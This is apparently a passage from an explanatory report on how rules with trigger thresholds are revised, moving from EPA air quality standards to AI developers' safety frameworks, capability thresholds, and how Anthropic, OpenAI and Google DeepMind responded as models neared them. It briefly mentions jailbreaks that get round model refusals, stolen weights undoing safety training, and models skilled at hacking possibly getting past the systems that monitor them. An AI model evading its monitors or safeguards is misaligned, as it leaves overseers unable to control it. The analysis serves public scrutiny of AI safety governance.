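The response was quick once scientists had published the evidence, but they published it about six years after the emissions began to rise. The treaty's official indicator is the production and consumption that governments report, which omits illegal production. Scientists detected the breach by measuring the air independently, and they located it because two stations happened to lie downwind. The parties have since worked on extending monitoring to regions without such stations.

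### Air quality standards in the United States

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air. The health standards must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and EPA may not consider cost when setting them. In 1977, Congress required EPA to complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards every five years and make whatever revisions are appropriate. McCray and colleagues describe this requirement as a last-minute detail in reconciling the House and Senate bills. EPA may also revise the standards sooner.

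The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee checks EPA's summary of the research, then recommends whether to change the standard. EPA then proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The administrator can reject the committee's advice but must publish an explanation for any important difference from it.

#### From total dust to fine particles

Particle pollution illustrates why such reviews should cover what a standard measures as well as the limit it sets. The first standard, set in 1971, limited the total weight of particles in the air because officials were worried about visible smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles were more closely associated with illness, since people breathe them deeper into their lungs. In 1987 EPA switched to PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across), and in 1997 it added a standard for PM2.5 (no more than 2.5 micrometres).

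Harvard's influential Six Cities study followed more than 8,000 adults and found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles, after allowing for differences in smoking, occupation, education and weight. Oye notes that follow-up work through the 1990s could also capture the effects of policy, because the air in some of the cities had become cleaner.

After the 1997 decision, Congress gave EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had requested. The National Academy of Sciences helped plan a ten-year research programme and kept checking that the money went to the questions that mattered most for the coming reviews. The move to PM2.5 came before the programme, but the research supplied evidence for later decisions on how strict the limit should be. McCray and colleagues consider this the most fully developed example of planned adaptation that they found.

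The money was small compared with the benefits at stake. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules produced about three quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and that reducing particles accounted for 90 per cent of those. Together, these estimates put the share from particle controls at about two thirds of the total, though the uncertainty is very large.

#### Deadlines that work only when someone sues

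EPA had met the five-year review deadline only twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2023). But the deadline allows anyone who wants a review to ask a court to order one. An environmental group did so for lead, and in 2005 a federal court gave EPA until September 2008 to finish. A court order and a consent agreement also partly prompted the particle standard that EPA published in January 2013 (Esworthy, *Air Quality*, 2015).

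This arrangement depends on someone wanting the review. By April 2026 five of the six pollutants were overdue, as Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reports:

| Pollutant | Health standard dates from | Last review completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 |

No suit was pending to force any of these reviews. Environmental groups, which usually bring such cases, feared what the current administration would decide. McCray and colleagues had speculated in 2010 that public-interest groups avoid reopening rules because they expect to be at a disadvantage against companies. Even if either side can enforce a deadline, neither has a reason to when the groups that want stricter limits distrust the reviewer and industry is content with the existing limits.

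The deadline may also be too short. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might be adequate, given the pace of science and of the reviews. A House bill, the *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024*, would have extended the interval to ten years. More reviews might then have finished on time, but EPA could also have lawfully left an outdated standard in place for twice as long.

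#### The fate of the 2024 standard

EPA kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in December 2020. Some members of its advisory committee had pointed to studies that found more deaths in places where average pollution was below 12, but the administrator sided with members who doubted such studies. The administrator also noted that average pollution across the main studies was 13.5, above the limit.

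Under President Biden, EPA reopened the question in 2021 without waiting for the next five-year review. It published a supplement covering the most relevant new studies, and the replacement committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest recommended one between 10 and 11. In February 2024, EPA set the limit at 9, the middle of the majority's range.

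Industry groups and Republican-led states sued. The court had already heard the case when President Trump returned to office. EPA first told the court that it planned to write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it asked the court to strike the standard down, which would have restored the limit of 12. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove its predecessor's policies. If the court had agreed, EPA would have avoided proposing a change, answering public comments and explaining why it now disagreed with its scientific committee.

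EPA and the industry groups argued that every revision, even one outside the five-year cycle, requires a thorough review, which the 2022 supplement was not. They also argued that the agency should have considered costs. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). The word "thorough" appears in the sentence about five-year reviews but not in the next one, which allows earlier revisions. The court called the five-year duty an "action-forcing device" and reasoned that requiring a full review every time would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science.

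The industry groups' concern has some merit, because an administration that can choose which new studies to assess might choose the ones that suit it. The court answered that anyone can object during the comment period that EPA has left out relevant studies, and that judges can still overturn a decision EPA hasn't adequately explained. These safeguards protect against crude selection but work less well against subtle selection, because judges defer heavily to the agency on scientific questions.

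The ruling also applies when EPA loosens a standard. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the present EPA, which wanted to reconsider the standard, now knows it can do so without a thorough review. It would still have to explain, without citing costs, why a higher limit protects health. Chemnick (2026) reports in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* that business groups asked the Court in August to take the case, arguing that EPA had skipped a proper review of the science and that a single change to a standard can impose enormous costs.

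EPA also delayed the standard by missing its two-year deadline, February 2026, for designating which areas exceeded the new limit. States and campaign groups sued, and in July a federal court in California ordered EPA to finish by 6 February 2027, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). EPA published its intended designations on 2 October, according to its *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*.

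Even without further setbacks, the remaining steps will take years. After the designations take effect, states have 18 months to submit plans, and most areas have until the end of the sixth calendar year to meet the limit. If the designations take effect in 2027, that deadline will be the end of 2033, twelve years after EPA decided that the old limit might be inadequate. The stricter limit has applied to construction permits for new factories since 2024.

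### Telling an honest revision from an evasion

People who want to escape a rule rarely admit it and instead argue, as honest reformers do, that the science has changed. Four questions help to tell the two groups apart.

A revision proposed on schedule, or before anyone knows whom the rule will affect, deserves more trust than one proposed as the measure falls due. It is also more credible when it comes from people who gain nothing by it than from those whom the rule restrains. Its proponents should be able to point to something learned since the last decision that bears on the danger itself. Someone who sincerely thinks that a threshold is in the wrong place can usually suggest a better one, or another way to guard against the same harm, rather than only removing the protection.

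The table applies these questions to four revisions.

| Revision | When | Who proposed it | Evidence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out, 1990 | Eight years before the 50% cut fell due | Governments, after expert panels reported | New measurements and calculations of ozone loss | Tightened |
| End of the zero-risk rule for pesticides, 1996 | After a court had ordered EPA to apply the rule | Members of Congress, with support from farmers and food companies | Some of the banned risks were tiny | Replaced by one safety standard for raw and processed food |
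| Fine particle limit lowered, 2024 | Outside the cycle, after a change of president | EPA | New health studies | Tightened |
| Request to strike down that limit, 2025 | Three months before EPA had to designate areas | EPA, joining industry groups | Legal arguments, with no new health evidence | Old limit restored |

The evidence is mixed, but on balance the pesticide reform was an honest loosening of the rule. It looks bad on timing and sponsorship, since Congress acted once the ban had begun to hurt farmers. But some of the banned risks were tiny, and Congress replaced the old protection instead of only removing it.

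Both particle decisions followed an election and a new president's order to review his predecessor's rules. They differ most in the evidence. In 2024 EPA published the studies it relied on, so that critics could dispute them, whereas the 2025 request would have changed the limit without anyone deciding whether 9 or 12 was safer. The new committee's unanimous vote in 2022 is weaker support for the lower limit than it seems, because the administration had chosen every member of the committee. The studies are better support, because researchers produced them without knowing who would be in office.

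A revision that tightens the rule automatically passes the fourth question, so it needs closer scrutiny on the other three. A company with a patented substitute may favour an unjustified ban, and an official may tighten a limit to please supporters. For any revision, it helps to ask whether its sponsors would have cited the same evidence if the rule had been about to affect someone else.

Outsiders can answer the fourth question most easily, by comparing the old text with the new, while motives are hard to prove. They will need to rely on this comparison more when the same organisation writes, follows and revises the rule, as the AI developer Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026.

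## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI developers write their own trigger rules, decide when a model has met them, and revise them. Each publishes a *safety framework*, a policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. The rules apply when a model reaches a described level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. Developers track ability because they need to act before a catastrophe happens. A model must also be capable of causing harm before anyone can cause harm with it, so ability is a leading indicator, as late loan payments are for a bank, although ability is much harder to measure.

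### An if-then commitment, step by step

The basic form is an *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays release or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined the AI developer Anthropic, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still would want to. A model that gave beginners expert-level advice could greatly increase the number of people able to try. Karnofsky sets a *tripwire*, his word for a capability threshold, at the point where a model could give a malicious person with a college education but no specialist training a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent.

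Once a model has that ability, the company may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its *weights*, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The company needs both safeguards because anyone who has the weights can completely undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Even without the weights, users in 2024 could get round nearly any refusal with certain patterns of dialogue, known as *jailbreaks*. A company that can't yet meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

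In the ideal test, beginners would attempt the real task with the model's help, while a control group used only textbooks and search engines. Nobody could run this test safely, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. A human expert could stand in for the model and advise beginners over a chat service, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated questions for real models. The easiest tests to run, and the most common in 2024, just ask a model questions about chemistry and biology.

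An easy test gives clear evidence only when the model fails it. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that answers them all may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. A model may also fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or pass because it had memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a *buffer*, so that the safeguards are required when tests suggest the tripwire is near. As in the mussel example, the buffer has to be large enough to cover the growth in ability while the company builds its safeguards.

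AI companies learn less from easy tests as models improve and start passing them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeds, no practical test remains that could show it to be harmless, so the company should act as though the model may well have crossed the tripwire.

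An if-then commitment can appeal to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while those who don't are agreeing to little more than testing. The commitment also gives a company a deadline to plan for. Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of finishing their safeguards in time.

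### Which dangers suit a tripwire

A tripwire is worth having only where the safeguards are costly or take long to prepare. If they are cheap, Karnofsky argues, a company should adopt them as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He also looks for a real possibility of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. AI fraud probably fails this test, because banks would spend more on detecting it after the first incidents and the losses might never grow that large.

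OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies similar criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets thresholds only for dangers that OpenAI can measure, that are new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and that cause immediate or irreversible harm. The harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

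Developers using such criteria still produce different lists. Karnofsky includes a tripwire for models that make professional persuasion far more cost-effective. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Persuasion is a borderline case because its damage may build up through many small effects, and Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than gradual harm.

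Karnofsky also concedes that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two, and that the commitments might not be ready if dangerous abilities arrived quickly. No test can fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, and the worst risks may be ones that nobody listed. The indicators at Davis-Besse were green despite the hole in the reactor lid for the same reason. Karnofsky replies that some safeguards, such as protecting the weights, would help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones. He has no similar answer to the problem of enforcement. He writes that voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that governments will have to regulate in the long run.

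### From Anthropic's safety levels to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled the policy's *AI Safety Levels* on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow for handling dangerous organisms. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

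Anthropic left level 4 and everything above it undefined, but promised to write the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. This was sensible, because the company would know more by then, and it tied the revision to an event, whereas most review clauses use a date. But it also meant that Anthropic would write each stricter rule shortly before the rule began to constrain it, when it could guess which of its own products would be affected. In March 2025 the company dropped the promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

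OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to produce similar frameworks before the next summit in France. Under the pledge, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to assess whether its models have breached them. Each also agrees not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

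However, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". The signatories promised to explain how they chose them, but seven months later Karnofsky found that the published frameworks still did not. He excused this by arguing that thorough research could take years, while models would keep improving. That is a reasonable defence of a first version, but it becomes less convincing with each later one.

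In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Every company scored below 50%. Most had set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept, and most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores cover only the companies' written frameworks, and their actual practices may be better or worse.

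### Three frameworks compared

The table compares three frameworks by the parts of a trigger rule. The Anthropic column describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the current version on 2 December. The OpenAI column describes the April 2025 edition of its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026. The Google DeepMind column describes the first edition (2024), which the company has since revised. That edition is the weakest of the three designs because it does not fix in advance which protective measures follow a finding.

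| Part | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests and other evidence about a model's abilities and behaviour | Tests in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Early warning tests |
| Threshold | Four, covering known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" in each area | "Critical capability levels" |
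| Finding | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Leaders decide on safeguards, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | The company |
| Measure | The company's own plan for each threshold, with stricter safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards chosen case by case. If they are late, a pause or further protocols |
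| Revision | Board approves, after consulting an outside trust | Periodic review of the areas covered | Later edition to match safeguards to levels |

OpenAI's two thresholds work roughly like the yellow and red triggers in wildlife plans. In self-improvement, for example, a High model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. This finding requires only tighter security, but it also serves as a warning to make the investments OpenAI will need before a model becomes Critical. The required measures also differ by area. A model skilled at breaking into computers might get past the systems that monitor it, so High ability in cybersecurity requires safeguards against *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally.

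The halt at Critical is the firmest measure in the table, but it lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the 2025 edition, objects that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical models or stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Leaving the response for later was easier to defend while such models seemed distant. By September 2026, OpenAI had its first Critical model, Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

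Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate the work of a top research team, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm with the model or its stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, assess its models for misalignment and publish the results. The research and logging plans come from its safety roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. It could meet all of these goals and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

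The company's firmest commitments are about disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly available models and explains whether it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it internally uses a model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

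Anthropic's framework requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic normally decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, can also call for a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewer. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, which makes a misleading report harder to conceal.

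The first edition of Google DeepMind's framework had the same defect as the Pinedale gas field plan. The company described its thresholds and a range of safeguards but did not specify which safeguards each threshold required. A finding that a model had reached a threshold would therefore have obliged the company to choose something from the range, but it could have chosen a mild measure.

### Why the thresholds are in words

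Most of these thresholds contain no number. Developers say nobody yet knows which number to use, and Anthropic's experience somewhat supports this. Its 2023 policy was quite exact. It called for tests every three months, devoted 1 per cent of computing power to drawing out a model's full abilities, and defined a buffer as a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.

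Anthropic (2026) reports that after a year it found it had broken several of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, though Anthropic explained that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence anyway. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

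In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months, dropped the fixed buffer and stopped naming its tests in advance. Instead, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that a fixed test could miss a new danger or trigger the safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It later gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models for the same reason.

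There is a safety argument for replacing fixed tests with affirmative cases. Under a fixed test, a model that fails counts as safe, even if the test has become a poor one. An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the company, but at present the company also mostly judges the case itself. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Without third-party review, outsiders can't easily identify a breach, because it is harder to tell that an argument was too weak than that a test was three days late.

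A rule can set a numerical threshold and still offer little protection. Under the framework xAI published in August 2025, a model was acceptable for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a public test of honesty. Anyone could check that threshold, but a model that lied in two out of five answers would meet it.

#### Measuring faster progress

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest to define. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, this capability becomes Critical when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Four months at that pace would bring twenty months of progress, by 2024 standards, before the company had to halt. OpenAI therefore adds a leading indicator, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, but gives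 no number for it.

Anthropic tries to act earlier by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. Its threshold is met if progress doubles compared with the fastest sustained rate it saw without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the wording again in July and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

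The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for the mule deer. OpenAI compares the help a beginner gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools, and the baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. If developers compared each model with whatever was on the market, every release could add a little help without any of them reaching the threshold.

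### When competitors have weaker safeguards

A company that stops to build safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the world may be no safer as a result. Karnofsky's primer suggests including an "escape clause" in early commitments, which would let a company abandon them if a developer that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models.

OpenAI adopted a narrower version in 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

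Anthropic always reserved a similar right, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026, Karnofsky points out that the earlier texts had allowed Anthropic to remove key commitments if other developers did not match them, but that readers could easily think the company had given up that option.

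The 2026 rewrite turned the exception into the starting point. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release for the sake of safety in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
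- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

An escape clause binds a company until it can show that a competitor is behaving badly, whereas Anthropic's new terms require it to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its competitors are behaving well. The difference matters most when little is known about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information. It may still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

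All these clauses are based on the idea that a company should consider the risk it adds to what already exists. This reasoning is persuasive for some kinds of misuse. If a beginner can already get dangerous advice from one model, a second model with the same weakness makes less difference. The reasoning is much less persuasive for misalignment, because a competitor's carelessness does not make a company's own model easier to control. The clauses can also reinforce each other, since two companies may each relax their safeguards and cite the other as the reason.

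Anthropic has added a procedural obstacle to this. When a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also describe how the competitors compare and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The Montreal Protocol countered the same problem by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. Governments could impose similar restrictions on AI companies, but the companies can't impose them on one another.

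## What happened when AI models approached the thresholds

In 2025 several AI models came so close to a capability threshold that their developers couldn't tell whether the models had reached it. When the threshold concerned biological weapons, the developers activated safeguards without waiting to find out. Anthropic maintained for months that its models were below the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026 it declared that threshold met, citing what it expected from future models.

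### Biology: acting without a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its Level 3 safeguards for the first time. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model could do it. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

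The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also tightened the protection of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, however, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. This explanation is plausible and concerns the danger itself, but changing a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion.

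Anthropic later wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. The models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, but passing them doesn't show that a beginner could do the work in a laboratory.

Finding out requires laboratory trials with beginners. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site had similar problems. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that resembled the steps in producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, but the AI group did better on four of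 the five separate tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but their data were consistent with anything from a modest hindrance (0.74) to more than a doubling (2.62). They published in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

A slow trial is useful if it finds a large effect, because newer models are unlikely to be less helpful than the one tested. A trial that finds little effect, or an unclear one, can't rule out a large effect from models released since. A company that relies on such trials therefore has to add their duration to its lead time.

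Within weeks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The following month Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think knew enough in some scenarios to reach an early-warning threshold, which its framework places below the critical level. The company continued testing and took further precautions. The early-warning threshold gave Google DeepMind a category for uncertain cases, whereas the other two companies had to treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold that it might not have reached.

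All three decisions make sense under the cost formula for setting thresholds. A missed threshold could contribute to mass deaths, while a false alarm mostly inconveniences biologists when the classifiers block their legitimate questions. Anthropic lets trusted users apply for exemptions. It also found that it could adopt the safeguards alone at reasonable cost.

But activating a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its past assessment of the risk from known weapons, but to no higher than "low". A company that had argued only about whether its model had reached the threshold could easily have missed such a gap. The gap came to light because Anthropic now had to account for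 its safeguards in a regular public report.

### The rewriting of February 2026

When one of its models reached a threshold, Anthropic planned to adopt the safeguards itself and hoped to use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to do the same. The ambiguous results in biology undermined that plan. They justified caution inside the company, but Anthropic conceded that it was too uncertain to make a strong case for action across the industry.

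Anthropic gave two further reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. First, politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress in the US federal government. Second, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

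Version 3.0 instead separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic replaced this with a roadmap of goals, which it promised to grade in public, and began issuing risk reports. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Another was to propose a "regulatory ladder" of laws that become stricter as the risk rises. Anthropic also promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it had failed to reach it.

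Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had pushed for it for about a year, defended it in a post. He thought that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop or to meet standards it could not reach, so he had felt pressure to find that models lacked the capability. This is the strongest part of his defence, because he experienced the pressure himself. World Health Organization officials faced the same kind of pressure in 2014, when they hesitated to declare an Ebola emergency because they feared the consequences.

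However, loosening the protective measure is only one remedy for a distorted finding. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let an outside body make the finding, as the United States gave accident investigation to a board independent of the aviation regulator. A company has good reason to do this when its staff feel pressure to reach a convenient answer.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on open reporting but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. Anthropic kept four thresholds, but most of the measures that follow from reaching them are now plans or public goals.

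The four questions for telling an honest revision from an evasion have mixed answers here. Anthropic made the change before its models reached the higher levels, but after they had come close enough for it to see what it might lose under the old policy. Anthropic, the company that the rule restrained, proposed the change itself. Its evidence was real, and much of it concerned how hard it is to test models and protect their weights, but none of it suggested that the dangers were smaller than Anthropic had thought in 2023. As for protection, regular risk reports and outside reviews give the public information that the old policy did not, but nobody can use them to stop a release.

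Version 3.0 therefore loosened the policy, though Anthropic did this openly. It published its reasons, admitted that parts of its original plan had failed and kept the earlier versions online. Its argument that the measure was too burdensome for one company to take without its competitors may be right, but a company could say the same of almost any safeguard its competitors refused to adopt.

### The threshold for automated research

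The new policy soon faced a test over its threshold for AI research. If models do most of the work of improving models, progress could become so fast that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or progress accelerates dramatically.

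Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The baseline pace must have lasted at least three model generations.

In Anthropic's example, the ninefold gain in a normal year comes from tripling both computing power and the efficiency of training methods. If progress runs at r times its normal rate, the yearly gain is 9 to the power r, or 81-fold at twice the normal rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research can run into other limits, such as a shortage of computing power.

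In July 2026, Anthropic amended the definition to address cases where progress stays at its old pace only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Such cases do not meet the threshold, even though AI is contributing a great deal, because the company wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The amendment took effect a week before the end of the period covered by the next risk report. The timing looks bad, but the change probably made little difference, because later evidence pointed to a real rise in the pace of progress.

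#### From "very low" to "less confident"

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Its argument relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced the researchers.

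METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported this and nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. So the conclusion was probably right, but readers could not have established it from the report. METR asked Anthropic for evidence that would give earlier warning than a survey.

In its second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe AI had doubled its speed. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Claude had already mastered the best of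 the company's task-based tests, so they could no longer measure how much better a new model was.

Anthropic's response to doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold had changed since 2025. In biology, it activated safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In AI research, the policy applies only if the company *determines* that a model has reached the threshold, so growing doubt didn't change the result. The reason may be that Anthropic could afford classifiers but doubts that any company alone can provide security against leading states, one of the safeguards it recommends for automated research.

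#### METR's estimate

Between August and October, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

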